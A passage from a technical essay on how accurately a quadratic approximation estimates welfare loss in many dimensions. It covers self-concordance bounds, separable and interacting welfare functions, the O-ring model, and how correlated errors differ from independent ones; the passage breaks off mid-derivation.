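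Self-concordance also limits how much the curvature changes in directions other than that of δ. At a local norm r below 1, the curvature in every direction is between (1 − r)² and 1/(1 − r)² times its value at x*. These factors are 0.81 and 1.23 for r = 0.1, and 0.25 and 4 for r = 0.5. Farina calls a self-concordant function "almost quadratic" in this sense inside the Dikin ellipsoid of radius 1. He gives r³/(3(1 − r)) as a limit on the gap between the loss and the quadratic estimate, which is easier to use than the logarithms. This limit is 7.4 per cent of the estimate at r = 0.1 and 67 per cent at r = 0.5.

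The local norm depends on the units of welfare, though not on the units of the outcome. Suppose someone reports ln x − x in units a hundred times as large, so that every loss becomes a hundredth of its old value. The local norm of a displacement of 0.5 falls from 0.5 to 0.05, but the quadratic estimate is just as inaccurate as before. The rescaled loss also fails the condition unless the constant 2 is replaced with 20. *Lectures on optimization* handles such cases with a parameter κ, which is 10 here. The Hessian is stable in an ellipsoid of radius 1/κ, or 0.1 in the local norm, which corresponds to a displacement of 1, the same as in the old units.

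The other caution is that a displacement with a local norm below 1 can still leave the permitted region. If a law forbids x below 0.5, the loss δ − ln(1 + δ) is still self-concordant at every permitted point, but a displacement of −0.6, with a local norm of 0.6, leads to a forbidden outcome. TTIC therefore assumes in these results that the whole path is permitted. Farina instead includes in the definition the requirement that the ellipsoid of radius 1 lie inside the region.

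A sum of self-concordant functions is self-concordant with the same constant, 2. A welfare function built from thousands of logarithms therefore has the same guaranteed radius, in the local norm, as one built from a single logarithm. The third step of the challenge is right about the guarantee in this case, because the radius does not grow with d, while the local norm of many separate errors does. As before, the region of validity may still be much larger than the guaranteed region, because the limits in the table are worst cases and a particular displacement need not come near either of them.

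### What holds at any distance

When a displacement is too long for any of these guarantees to apply, the planner may not know how accurate the quadratic estimate is, but can still say a good deal about the loss.

**A lower limit from concavity.** If an outcome moves t times as far in the same direction, with t ≥ 1, the loss is at least t times as large:

L(tδ) ≥ tL(δ).

The point δ lies a fraction 1/t of the way from 0 to tδ. Since the loss is convex and is zero at 0, the loss at δ is at most 1/t of the loss at tδ. In the worked example for the ball bound, every displacement of length 3 causes a loss of at least 4.05, which is the smallest quadratic estimate less 10 per cent. A displacement of length 30 therefore causes a loss of at least 40.5. This bound is weak, since the quadratic estimate would be at least 450, but it shows that losses do not level off outside the region of validity.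 If welfare has a floor, such as a total of 100 that cannot fall below zero, it can be concave only if the range of possible outcomes is limited.

Katsevich uses the same argument with the local norm. If the curvature stays at least half its starting value in every direction up to a local norm of ρ, the exact formula gives a loss of at least ρ²/4 at that distance. At larger distances, the loss is at least ρ/4 times the local norm.

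**An upper limit from the greatest curvature.** If curvature is nowhere above K, replacing the curvature in the exact formula by K‖δ‖² gives

L(δ) ≤ ½K‖δ‖².

*SingCubic* (2020) gives a general form of this inequality alongside the cubic one. The cubic inequality bounds the error of the quadratic estimate, while this one bounds the loss itself and does not require the Hessian to change slowly. With 10,000 components each off by 0.01 and K = 2, the loss is at most 1. If curvature is also nowhere below m, the loss is at least ½m‖δ‖². The quadratic estimate lies between the same two bounds, so it is wrong by a factor of at most K/m, whatever the length of δ. When K is twice m, the estimate is between half and double the true loss, however many components there are.

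**A limit from the error in the objective.** Suppose that a planner maximises a stated objective that differs from W, and let g be the gradient of the difference at the point where the planner stops. The total slope there is zero, so the gradient of the loss equals g. If curvature is nowhere below m, the loss at x* (which is zero) lies above the tangent at the stopping point by at least ½m‖δ‖²:

0 ≥ L(δ) − gᵀδ + ½m‖δ‖².

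Since gᵀδ is at most ‖g‖‖δ‖, the loss is at most ‖g‖‖δ‖ − ½m‖δ‖². This expression is largest when ‖δ‖ = ‖g‖/m, which gives

L(δ) ≤ ‖g‖²/(2m).

If 10,000 components of the gradient are each wrong by 0.01 and m = 1, the planner loses at most 0.5. For quadratic welfare and a linear error, the loss is exactly ½gᵀH⁻¹g, which reaches this bound when g points in the direction of least curvature. The proof does not use a Taylor expansion around x*, so the bound holds however far the planner's choice is from x*.

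The formula needs a positive lower bound on curvature, which W = ln x − x lacks because its curvature, 1/x², falls towards zero as x grows. A planner who understates the cost by nine tenths maximises ln x − 0.1x, chooses x = 10 and loses 6.70. With g = 0.9 and the curvature of 1 at x*, the formula would limit the loss to 0.405. Self-concordance can replace the curvature condition. Let λ = √(gᵀ(∇²L)⁻¹g), with the Hessian taken at the stopping point. TTIC proves that the loss is at most −λ − ln(1 − λ) if λ is below 1, and *Bandit Convex Optimisation* gives the simpler limit λ² for λ up to ½. A planner who understates the cost by a tenth has λ = 0.111, so the first bound limits the loss to 0.0067, compared with a true loss of 0.00575. If the planner understates it by half, λ = 1 and neither bound applies.

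**A limit that needs no calculus.** Let V be the stated objective, and suppose that V(x) is within e of W(x) for every possible outcome. Let x̂ be the outcome that maximises V. Then

W(x̂) ≥ V(x̂) − e, because V and W differ by at most e at x̂,

V(x̂) ≥ V(x*), because x̂ maximises V,

V(x*) ≥ W(x*) − e, because V and W differ by at most e at x*.

Together, these give W(x̂) ≥ W(x*) − 2e, so the planner loses at most 2e. A planner who falls short of the maximum of V by a loses at most 2e + a. These bounds don't require either function to be smooth or concave, and they don't depend on the number of components. The 2e bound can't be lowered in general. If two outcomes have true welfare 10 and 8 and the stated objective gives both of them 9, then e = 1, and a planner who picks the second loses 2, which is exactly 2e.

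For small smooth errors, this limit is much weaker than the quadratic estimate. Suppose x can range from 0 to 2 and a planner maximises ln x − 0.9x instead of the true objective, W = ln x − x. The planner's objective exceeds W by 0.1x, which ranges from 0 to 0.2. Subtracting 0.1 from the planner's objective changes no decision and brings it within 0.1 of W everywhere, so the planner loses at most 0.2. The true loss is 0.00575, about a thirty-fifth of that.

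The number of components can also matter because e can grow with it. Suppose V and W are both sums of 10,000 terms, and each term of V is within 0.001 of its counterpart in W. The errors may all have the same sign at one outcome and the opposite sign at another. Then e can be as large as 10, and the planner can be sure only that the loss is at most 20.

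## Separate parts and interacting parts of welfare

The guarantees for a ball or an ellipsoid are worst cases. How much better a particular welfare function does depends largely on whether an error in one component changes the loss from errors in the others. Four loss functions show the range. Three of them have the identity matrix as their Hessian at the optimum, so errors of 0.05 in 10,000 components give all three a quadratic estimate of 12.5. Their true losses are 12.1, 14.4 and 11.8, and the differences grow much larger as the number of components increases.

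### Ten thousand separate logarithms

Welfare is separable if it is a sum of functions of one component each. Suppose that each of d goods contributes ln x − x, as in the running example, so that the loss is

L(δ) = Σ(δᵢ − ln(1 + δᵢ)).

If every δᵢ is 0.05, the true loss per good is 0.00121 and the estimate is 0.00125. For 10,000 goods, the true loss is 12.10 and the estimate is 12.50. The estimate is 3.3 per cent too high in both cases.

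This displacement has a local norm of 5, far outside the ellipsoid of radius 1 where self-concordance gives an upper bound on the loss. The lower bound still applies at that distance and equals 3.21. A displacement with one good off by 5 and the rest perfect has exactly this loss. Its local norm is also 5 and its quadratic estimate is also 12.5, but that estimate is nearly four times the true loss. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on more than the local norm.

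The number of goods drops out because it affects every term of the Taylor expansion equally. For one component the cubic term is L‴δ³/6 and the quadratic term is L″δ²/2, so the ratio of cubic to quadratic is

L‴δ/(3L″).

For ln x − x, this ratio is −2δ/3, or −3.3 per cent at δ = 0.05. With d identical goods, all with the same error, both terms are d times as large, so the ratio is the same. The later terms also grow in proportion to d.

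The goods need not be identical. If each good's estimate is within 10 per cent of that good's loss, the total estimate is within 10 per cent of the total loss, because no good's loss is negative. With logarithms, this holds as long as no good is more than about 0.15 from its value at x*. The region of validity therefore contains a cube extending about 0.15 to either side of x* in every component. The cube's corners are about 0.15√d from x*, which is about 15 for 10,000 goods. As the number of goods grows, the region's extent towards the corners grows as fast as the displacement does, contrary to the third step of the challenge.

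The largest errors matter more than the root-mean-square error. Suppose 9,999 goods are 5 per cent above their best amounts and one is 99 per cent below. The true loss is 15.7 and the quadratic estimate is 13.0, which is 17 per cent too low. The one good that falls short causes 3.6 of the true loss, almost a quarter, but contributes only 0.49 to the estimate.

### Prudence

Economists already measure how fast curvature changes, but for a different purpose. In *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large*, Kimball (1990) studied how much people save because their future income is uncertain. If v(x) is the utility of future consumption x, Kimball defines absolute prudence as −v‴/v″ and relative prudence as −xv‴/v″. When future income carries a small risk, a person needs extra wealth to keep consuming as much today, and the amount is about absolute prudence times half the variance of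 the risk.

Now let each good have benefit v(x) and a constant cost per unit. The cost is linear, so it has no effect on second or third derivatives. If s is the error as a fraction of the best amount, the ratio of the cubic term to the quadratic term is

−(relative prudence) × s/3.

Relative prudence is the percentage by which curvature falls when x rises by one per cent. When it is positive, the quadratic estimate overstates the loss from a small excess and understates the loss from a small shortage.

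Economists often assume constant relative risk aversion, where v′(x) = x^(−γ) and a larger γ means a stronger dislike of risk. Differentiating twice more gives a relative prudence of γ + 1, so the ratio is −(γ + 1)s/3. The logarithm is the case γ = 1. If every good is 5 per cent above its best amount, the cubic term is 3.3 per cent of the quadratic term for γ = 1, 6.7 per cent for γ = 3 and 16.7 per cent for γ = 9. The estimate is too high by 3.3, 6.7 and 17.1 per cent, so the cubic term accounts for nearly all of the error. These percentages are the same for every d.

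A planner who knows only the strength of risk aversion can still put a lower limit on the cubic term. Kimball shows that absolute prudence exceeds absolute risk aversion, −v″/v′, whenever absolute risk aversion falls as wealth rises, and he calls that condition almost universally accepted. Relative prudence then exceeds γ, so the cubic term is at least γs/3 of the quadratic term. Quadratic utility, by contrast, has zero prudence, so a risk to future income has no effect on saving and the quadratic estimate of a loss is exact.

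### Dividing a budget by the wrong weights

The components of a budget interact at least through their total, since money spent on one line is not available for another. Suppose a planner has a budget B and welfare is W = Σwᵢ ln xᵢ, where xᵢ is the spending on line i and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. Welfare is highest when each line's share of the budget equals its weight, so xᵢ = wᵢB. The marginal welfare of spending is then 1/B on every line. Errors in spending add up to zero because the budget is fixed, so their first-order effects cancel even though W has a nonzero slope.

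A planner who uses slightly wrong weights uᵢ spends uᵢB on each line. Subtracting one level of welfare from the other gives a loss of

Σwᵢ ln(wᵢ/uᵢ).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true weights and the weights used, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions or probabilities is from another. The formula is exact for errors of any size. If line i's weight is wrong by a fraction sᵢ, the quadratic estimate is ½Σwᵢsᵢ², half the weighted average of the squared errors.

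Suppose all the weights are equal, but half of them are 10 per cent too high and half 10 per cent too low. For any even number of lines, the true loss is −½(ln 1.1 + ln 0.9) = 0.005025 and the estimate is 0.005. Wasting half a per cent of the budget and dividing the rest perfectly would cause the same loss. Unlike the loss under the sum of logarithms, this loss doesn't grow with d, because each line's weight shrinks as lines are added.

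An error must be measured relative to the weight it affects. With 10,000 equal weights of 0.0001, an absolute error of 0.0001 is small but as large as the weight itself. If half the weights are too low by that amount, their lines get no money and the loss is infinite, although the quadratic estimate is only 0.5.

The same function appears in a well-known gambling problem. *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty* (2023) describes John Kelly's model, in which a gambler bets all of his capital at every race and splits it among the horses. The long-run growth rate of his wealth is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the bookmaker's estimated probabilities from the true ones, minus the divergence of his own. His errors therefore reduce the growth rate by exactly the divergence between the true probabilities and those he used. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) derives the same result for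 a bet with two outcomes. If all the horses are equally likely to win, errors of ±10 per cent in the gambler's probabilities reduce the growth rate by 0.005025 per race. After 100 races he typically has about 40 per cent less than he would have with the right probabilities.

We can also vary how well spending on one line makes up for a shortage on another. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two quantities when their relative price changes by one per cent. Goods with a low elasticity are complements here, and those with a high one are substitutes. Replace W with (1/a) ln Σwᵢxᵢᵃ, where a = 1 − 1/σ. As σ approaches 1, this becomes the weighted sum of logarithms. With equal weights, the loss from a wrong division is a Rényi divergence, a generalisation of the Kullback–Leibler divergence that *Gambling and Rényi Divergence*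 (2019) derives for gamblers with a wider family of utility functions. Errors of ±10 per cent then cause these losses:

| Elasticity of substitution | True loss | Quadratic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00503 | 0.005 |
| 1/3 | 0.01503 | 0.015 |
| 1/10 | 0.0452 | 0.05 |
| 1/20 | 0.0700 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.1054 | infinite |

Making the lines three times harder to substitute triples both the loss and the estimate. The estimate goes wrong only when the lines are nearly useless without each other, and then it is too high. At an elasticity of zero, welfare depends only on the line with the greatest shortage. An error of 10 per cent on that line costs 10 per cent of the budget, so the loss is first-order and the curvature at the optimum is infinite. The number of lines makes no difference at any elasticity.

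### Interactions that leave the estimate accurate

Computer scientists have found a similar pattern in a problem called matrix scaling. Given a table of non-negative numbers, the task is to find a multiplier for each row and column that gives the table prescribed totals. Allen-Zhu, Oliveira and colleagues (2017), in *Much Faster Algorithms for Matrix Scaling*, solve it by minimising a convex function whose components xⱼ are the logarithms of the column multipliers:

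f(x) = Σᵢ rᵢ ln(Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ e^(xⱼ)) − Σⱼ cⱼxⱼ.

Here Aᵢⱼ are the entries of the table, and rᵢ and cⱼ are the required totals. The columns interact because each row contributes the logarithm of a sum over all columns. The function is not self-concordant everywhere, so the usual guarantee for Newton's method does not apply. Allen-Zhu and colleagues show instead that the second-order approximation is reasonably accurate when no component of δ exceeds 1/8 in size. The loss, measured from the minimum, is between one third and twice the quadratic estimate.

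For small errors, a direct calculation gives a tighter result. In the direction of δ, the curvature of each logarithm is a weighted variance of the components of δ. Its rate of change is the third central moment, the weighted average of the cubed deviations from the mean. If every component lies between −ε and ε, no deviation exceeds 2ε, so the third moment is at most 2ε times the variance. The curvature therefore changes by a factor of at most e^(2ε) along the whole path. By the exact formula for the loss, the loss then differs from the estimate by a fraction of at most about 2ε/3, or 3.4 per cent for ε = 0.05, however many columns the table has. At ε = 1/8, the loss is within 9 per cent of the estimate.

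*Matrix Scaling and Balancing via Box Constrained Newton's Method* (2017), an independent paper on the same problem, turns this pattern into a definition. A convex function is second-order robust if its Hessian changes by at most a factor of e², about 7.4, between any two points that differ by no more than 1 in every component. The constants are arbitrary, since rescaling converts one choice into another. The important part is that the neighbourhood is a cube, so for such a function a planner can judge the estimate's accuracy by the largest single error and ignore the length ε√d.

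### A limit that all components share

The challenge is correct for a loss that depends on the components only through the length of the displacement. Let

L(δ) = −½ρ² ln(1 − ‖δ‖²/ρ²),

where ρ is the distance at which the loss becomes infinite. A cabinet of electronic parts with one cooling system is a rough physical analogy. A stray current in any part produces heat in proportion to its square, the heat from all the parts adds up, and the whole cabinet fails when the total reaches what the cooling can remove.

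The Taylor expansion of this loss is

L(δ) = ½‖δ‖² + ‖δ‖⁴/(4ρ²) + …

so the Hessian at x* is the identity matrix, as it was for the sum of logarithms, and the cubic term is zero. With an error of ε in every component, the ratio of the quartic term to the quadratic term is ε²d/(2ρ²). This ratio grows with the number of components. For ρ = 10 and ε = 0.05, the results are as follows.

| Components d | Displacement ε√d | Quadratic estimate | True loss |
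|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.1252 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 12.5 | 14.4 |
| 36,000 | 9.5 | 45 | 115 |
| 40,000 | 10 | 50 | infinite |

The estimate is within 10 per cent of the true loss for up to about 7,700 components. It is valid within a ball of radius 4.4 in any number of dimensions, and the challenge's formula (r/ε)² gives the right threshold. Above 40,000 components, the planner cannot make all these errors at once, because the outcome would lie beyond the limit.

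The components interact because error in one increases the loss from further error in the others. The slope of the loss along component i is δᵢ/(1 − ‖δ‖²/ρ²). With 36,000 components off by 0.05, the denominator is 0.1, so a little more error in any one of them adds ten times as much loss as it would if the others were perfect.

The Hessian at x* does not show this. Its off-diagonal entries are all zero, so a planner who checks only the second derivatives will conclude that the components are independent. Testing the components one at a time does not reveal the limit either. If a single component is off by 0.05, the loss is 0.00125 and differs from the quadratic estimate by about one part in 80,000. The planner would have to move many components together to discover the limit.

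The threshold depends on how many components share the limit, which may be far fewer than d. Suppose a budget of 10,000 lines is divided among 100 departments of 100 lines each, and each department has its own limit at ρ = 10. Each department loses 0.1252, so the total loss is 12.52, compared with an estimate of 12.5. Welfare is separable between these departments, although not within them, and adding more departments does not make the estimate less accurate. With a single limit for the whole budget, the loss is 14.4.

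### A loss that flattens

Interactions can also make errors cheaper as they accumulate. Keep ρ = 10 and let

L(δ) = ρ²(√(1 + ‖δ‖²/ρ²) − 1).

For short displacements, this loss is approximately ½‖δ‖², with the identity matrix as its Hessian, but for long ones it grows roughly as ρ‖δ‖. With errors of 0.05, doubling the number of components d always doubles the quadratic estimate, but when d is large, it increases the true loss by a factor of only about √2.

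For 10,000 components, the true loss is 11.8 and the estimate is 12.5. For 40,000, where the shared limit made the loss infinite, the true loss is 41.4 and the estimate is 50. The estimate exceeds the true loss by more than 10 per cent above 17,600 components. For a million components, the estimate is 1,250, about three times the true loss of 410.

A loss of roughly this shape arises when a common fallback comes into use as errors mount. For example, a manufacturer can absorb small gaps in its stock of parts and fill large ones from an outside supplier at a constant price per part. Welfare is concave in this example, so the loss never levels off completely. It can level off when welfare is not concave. In Mankiw's model, a firm can always pay the menu cost and correct its price, so it never has to lose more than that cost in a period, however wrong the old price has become.

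The quadratic estimate can therefore overstate or understate the loss. The two bounds from self-concordance have the same two shapes. As *Efficient and Near-Optimal Online Portfolio Selection* (2022) points out, the lower bound flattens into a straight line and the upper bound rises to infinity. To predict the direction of the error, the planner needs to know whether curvature rises or falls between x* and the actual outcome.

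### Complements, substitutes and real goods

Separable welfare fairly describes largely unrelated decisions, such as the doses doctors prescribe to different patients. Shared limits and fallbacks are more common within a single project, where one part's failure can make good work on the others worthless.

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models such projects. Its name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. In the model, a product requires n tasks, and qᵢ is the expected fraction of its value that survives task i. Output is proportional to the product q₁q₂…qₙ. Halving the quality of two tasks therefore reduces output by 75 per cent, even if the quality of the others is unchanged.

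Perfect performance in this model is a corner, q = 1, where a shortfall in one task reduces output in direct proportion. If each of 100 tasks preserves 99 per cent of the value, the product keeps 37 per cent of it. With 1,000 tasks, it keeps 0.004 per cent. These losses are first-order, so the quadratic estimate does not apply to them.

The quadratic estimate does apply to the errors behind the shortfalls if the shortfall in each task comes from a small error in some setting, such as the temperature of an oven. Let qᵢ = exp(−½δᵢ²), so that an error of 0.05 in one task loses 0.125 per cent of the value. The product of all the qᵢ is exp(−½‖δ‖²). Measured in logarithms, the loss is exactly ½‖δ‖², and the welfare function is separable. A firm that sells whatever comes out right is more interested in the share of output it loses, 1 − exp(−½‖δ‖²). If qᵢ is the chance that a task succeeds, a firm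 that must deliver a fixed number of sound products needs exp(½‖δ‖²) attempts for each one. All three measures have the same quadratic estimate.

| Tasks, each off by 0.05 | Quadratic estimate | Share of output lost | Extra attempts per sound product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.125 | 0.118 | 0.133 |
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 0.713 | 2.49 |
| 10,000 | 12.5 | 0.999996 | 268,000 |

The quadratic estimate is too high for the firm that sells what it can, because that firm can't lose more than its whole output. (Output is also no longer concave in δ at these distances.) The estimate is far too low for the firm that has to deliver. So whether complements make the estimate optimistic or pessimistic depends on what happens after a failure, and both errors become very large as tasks are added.

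Listing more tasks does not always make a product more fragile. Kremer stresses that raising n means choosing a process in which more things can go wrong. Splitting an existing task between two workers, one for the bolt and one for the nut, need not add any risk. He describes a waiter's work either as one task with a quality of 0.97 or as three tasks with a quality of about 0.99 each. Multiplying the three qualities gives the same overall quality, because only the description of the work has changed.

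Kremer thought his model supported the view that trade restrictions cause large welfare losses rather than "the proverbial small Harberger triangles". If a country blocks imports of one essential input, firms cannot get around the bottleneck and production may stop. This is a good reason to doubt small estimates of welfare loss when one component is badly wrong, but it is weaker evidence when thousands of components are each slightly wrong, which is the case the challenge describes.

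Substitutes weaken the interaction. Kremer's example is a cockpit with a second pilot who can take over if the first fails. Suppose a product requires 1,000 tasks, each task fails one time in a hundred, and a single failure ruins the product. Without backups, 0.004 per cent of products are sound. If every task has a backup that fails independently and just as often, a task goes wrong only once in 10,000 attempts, and 90 per cent of products are sound.

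Whole economies contain both patterns. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, Baqaee and Farhi (2017) examine Hulten's theorem. Under the theorem, a small productivity change in one industry affects total output in proportion to the industry's sales. Equal shocks to Walmart and to electricity production would therefore do equal damage, since each has sales of about 4 per cent of GDP. Baqaee and Farhi argue that industries are mostly complements, which amplifies bad shocks and dampens good ones, while firms within an industry are mostly substitutes, which has the reverse effect. For the oil shocks of the 1970s, allowing for the change in oil's share of sales raises the estimated loss from 0.23 to 0.61 per cent of world output. This approximation is linear rather than quadratic, and the shocks are large changes in a single industry. But it fails for the same reason, since a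 formula based on conditions at the starting point cannot allow for how those conditions change.

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, suggest that the value of humanity's whole future has the O-ring form. They treat it as a product of many factors, such as how well people understand wellbeing and how they treat digital minds. They call a future mostly great if it achieves at least half the value of the best feasible one. Seven factors at 90 per cent each fall short of that, since 0.9⁷ is 0.48. But multiplying factors does not by itself make small errors dangerous. If each factor is off by only 0.05 from its own optimum, as in the oven example, it keeps 99.875 per cent of its value, and it takes 555 such factors to lose half. The argument therefore depends mainly on how likely people are to get some factor badly wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite slavery and the treatment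 of farmed animals as evidence that whole societies have done so without noticing.

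## Independent errors and errors that share a direction

A shared limit or fallback that depends only on the length of the displacement treats positive and negative errors alike. Most welfare functions are more sensitive in some directions than in others, and for these the loss depends on how far the errors move the outcome in a sensitive direction, and therefore on whether they push the same way. Errors are aligned if they all push in one shared direction, and independent if knowing one gives no information about the others. Whether errors are aligned or independent also determines which term of the Taylor expansion first makes the quadratic estimate unreliable.

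### How errors add up along one direction

Let a be the vector with 1/√d in every entry. It has length 1 and points towards the outcome in which every component is too high. The displacement along a is the dot product a·δ, the sum of the errors divided by √d.

If every error is ε, the errors sum to εd and the displacement along a is ε√d, the entire length of δ. If the errors still have size ε but are independent and average zero, positive and negative ones largely cancel. The product of two different errors averages zero, so the squared sum averages dε², and the typical (root-mean-square) displacement along a is only ε. With 10,000 errors of size 0.05, the displacement along a is 5 when all the errors are equal and typically 0.05 when they are independent. The same calculation gives ε for any other direction chosen in advance. Independent errors still produce a total displacement of length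 ε√d, but it is spread over all d directions.

Real errors often lie between these extremes. Suppose that every pair of errors has correlation c, so that their product averages cε². There are d(d − 1) such products in the squared sum, which therefore averages dε² + d(d − 1)cε². Dividing by d and taking the square root gives

typical displacement along a = ε√(1 + (d − 1)c).

With c = 0.01 and d = 10,000, the errors move the outcome about 10ε along a, ten times as far as independent errors would. A correlation of 0.01 arises when the errors share a part about a tenth as large as each error. If ε is 0.05, the shared part is 0.005, and across 10,000 errors it moves the outcome by 0.5 along a.

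The common part begins to dominate once d exceeds about 1/c, which is 100 here. Beyond that point, the displacement along a is close to √c × ε√d, so it grows in proportion to √d, as it would for fully aligned errors.

A planner who compares two budget lines will hardly notice a correlation of 0.01 between their errors, since it takes more than 10,000 past budgets to tell it from zero. The average error across all the lines of one budget is much more informative, because averaging shrinks the individual parts of the errors to about 0.0005 but leaves the common part at 0.005.

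The common parts of errors come from shared inputs. If many firms set their prices using the same forecast of total demand, as Mankiw's firm does, a wrong forecast makes all their prices too high or too low together. A fixed budget has the opposite effect because it makes the errors sum to zero, so the displacement along a is zero.

Correlation can also change the quadratic estimate itself. If H is the identity matrix, the estimate is ½‖δ‖², and the signs of the errors don't matter. But if welfare depends on the total of the components, with curvature h, the estimate is ½h(Σδᵢ)², which averages ½hε²d(1 + (d − 1)c). For 10,000 components, a correlation of 0.01 makes this average 101 times as large as independent errors would. The estimate can still be accurate if the planner includes the correlation when calculating it.

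### Rounding errors as a parallel case

Numerical analysts have studied the same question for rounding errors. A computer rounds the result of nearly every operation, with a relative error of at most a small number u. When it multiplies n pairs of numbers and adds the products, the classical worst-case bound on the total error grows as n·u, because it allows for every rounding error pushing the total in the same direction. According to *A Refined Probabilistic Error Bound for Sums* (2021), a decades-old rule of thumb is that the error typically grows as √n·u instead. Higham and Mary proved this rule under the assumption that the rounding errors are independent and average zero.

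*Beyond atol and rtol* (2026) gives a version of their theorem for these sums of products. For n = 10,000, this version implies that the error stays below about 600u times the sum of the products' absolute values with a probability of more than 99.9 per cent. The worst-case bound is 10,000u times the same sum. The √n rule fits observed errors far better than the worst case does. Later theorems replace full independence with the weaker condition that each error averages zero given the ones before it.

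The assumption that errors average to zero is harder to drop, and *Bias- and Variance-Aware Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2024) warns that it may not hold in practice. If every rounding has a bias a tenth the size of the unit roundoff u, the biases add up to n·u/10 over n roundings, which exceeds √n·u once n is above 100. *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products* (2019) also derives bounds that grow as √n, but it notes the objection that rounding errors do not behave like random variables, and it describes determining when they act independently as difficult. A planner usually knows less about the sources of error in a budget than these analysts know about computer arithmetic, whose rules are known exactly.

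### A welfare function with one dangerous direction

To see how alignment affects the accuracy of the quadratic estimate, take a loss that is quadratic in every direction except a. Let u = (a·δ)/ρ, with ρ = 10, and let

L(δ) = ½(‖δ‖² − (a·δ)²) + ρ²(−u − ln(1 − u)).

The first part is the ordinary quadratic loss from the displacement at right angles to a. The second part is the loss along a, which becomes infinite when the displacement along a reaches 10. The Taylor expansion is

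L(δ) = ½‖δ‖² + (a·δ)³/(3ρ) + (a·δ)⁴/(4ρ²) + …

so H is the identity matrix. For 10,000 errors of 0.05 in either direction, the quadratic estimate is 12.5 for every combination of signs, but the true loss is not.

| Errors | Displacement along a | True loss |
|---|---|---|
| All upwards | 5 | 19.3 |
| All downwards | −5 | 9.5 |
| Correlation of 0.01 | about 0.5 either way | 12.496 or 12.504 |
| Independent | about 0.05 either way | 12.50000 |

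The quadratic estimate of welfare loss is 35 per cent too low when every component is too high, and 32 per cent too high when every component is too low. When the errors are independent, it is typically off by about four millionths of a unit of welfare.

A correlation of 0.01 does little harm with 10,000 components, even though it multiplies the displacement along a by ten. With a million components, the typical displacement along a is 5. If it is upwards, the loss along a is well above its quadratic estimate, and the total loss is about 1,257, against an estimate of 1,250. The gap is small because the direction a accounts for only about one per cent of the estimate, and the rest is exact. But if the common part of the errors is normally distributed, the displacement along a exceeds 10 in about 2.3 per cent of years, and the loss is then infinite.

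The sensitive direction need not have equal entries. If errors become dangerous when half the components are too high and the other half too low, a bias that raises every component equally doesn't move the outcome in that direction. A shared bias makes the quadratic estimate inaccurate only to the extent that it moves the outcome in a direction where the curvature of welfare changes quickly.

### A limit on the sum of the errors

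Suppose a government keeps a reserve S to cover net overspending across the d lines of its budget, and has to stop work when the reserve runs out. Aligned errors of size ε add up to εd, so they exhaust the reserve when ε = S/d. Independent errors typically add up to ε√d, so they exhaust it when ε is about S/√d. If the errors have a correlation of c, the critical size is S/√(d(1 + (d − 1)c)). For a reserve of 500, these formulas give the following errors per line.

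| Lines d | Aligned | Correlation of 0.01 | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.5 |

With a hundred times as many lines, the tolerance for independent errors falls by a factor of ten, while the tolerance for errors with a correlation of 0.01 falls by a factor of a hundred, as it does for aligned errors. A small correlation therefore removes most of the benefit of cancellation when there are many lines.

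The figures for correlated and independent errors are based on the typical size of the sum, so they allow errors that are too large for a government that wants to avoid running out. If the sum is normally distributed and its typical size equals S, it exceeds S about 16 per cent of the time. With errors a third as large, it exceeds S about 0.1 per cent of the time.

The outcomes that exhaust the reserve form a flat surface at a distance of S/√d from x*, so the surface comes closer as lines are added. This distance replaces the fixed ρ of the previous example. The fixed radius of validity assumed in the third step of the challenge is therefore too optimistic for this case. If the reserve grows in proportion to the number of lines, say S = sd, the government can tolerate aligned errors of size s for any d. Its tolerance for independent errors then rises as s√d, which is why insurers prefer to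 cover many unrelated risks.

### The typical size of the cubic term

In the example with one dangerous direction, independent errors make the cubic term negligible. To find out how large it can be for other welfare functions, choose coordinates in which H is the identity matrix. Let T be the d × d × d array of third derivatives of L at x*. The cubic term of the Taylor expansion is

(1/6) Σ Tᵢⱼₖ δᵢδⱼδₖ,

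where the sum runs over all i, j and k. Suppose that the errors in these coordinates are independent and normal with typical size ε, so that δᵢ = εZᵢ, where each Zᵢ has mean 0 and variance 1. If H was already diagonal, this only requires independent normal errors whose sizes are the same once each is measured in units set by its curvature.

The mean square of the cubic term is ε⁶/36 times the average of (Σ TᵢⱼₖZᵢZⱼZₖ)². Expanding the square gives products of six Z's, three from each copy of the sum. By a standard rule for normal variables, the average of such a product is the number of ways to divide the six into pairs of identical variables. There are 15 ways to pair six positions, and they fall into two groups.

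In 6 of the pairings, every position in the first copy has its partner in the second. Each of these contributes ‖T‖²_F, the sum of the squares of all the entries of T. In the other 9, two positions within each copy are partners, and the two left over pair with each other. Each of these contributes ‖tr T‖², where tr T is the vector whose ith entry is Σⱼ Tᵢⱼⱼ. This entry is the rate at which the sum of the curvatures along all the components changes as component i moves. The average is therefore 6‖T‖²_F + 9‖tr T‖², and the root-mean-square cubic term is

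ε³√(‖T‖²_F/6 + ‖tr T‖²/4).

*Tight Bounds on the Laplace Approximation Accuracy in High Dimensions* (Katsevich, 2023) derives the same average with Hermite polynomials. *The Laplace approximation accuracy in high dimensions* (Katsevich, 2024) uses the square-root formula, with ε = 1, to measure how skewed a probability distribution is compared with a normal approximation. Katsevich writes about statistics and does not extend the calculation to welfare. It carries over because it uses only the derivatives of a smooth function at its minimum, and the welfare loss is such a function.

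We can now bound the cubic term by the operator norm ‖T‖, which is the largest third derivative of L in any direction of unit length. Cut T into d matrices of size d × d. None of them stretches a vector by more than ‖T‖, so the squares of the entries of each matrix add up to at most d‖T‖². Over all d matrices, this gives ‖T‖_F ≤ d‖T‖. Similarly, the component of tr T along any unit vector is a sum of d terms, none larger than ‖T‖, so ‖tr T‖ ≤ d‖T‖. Putting both into the formula gives

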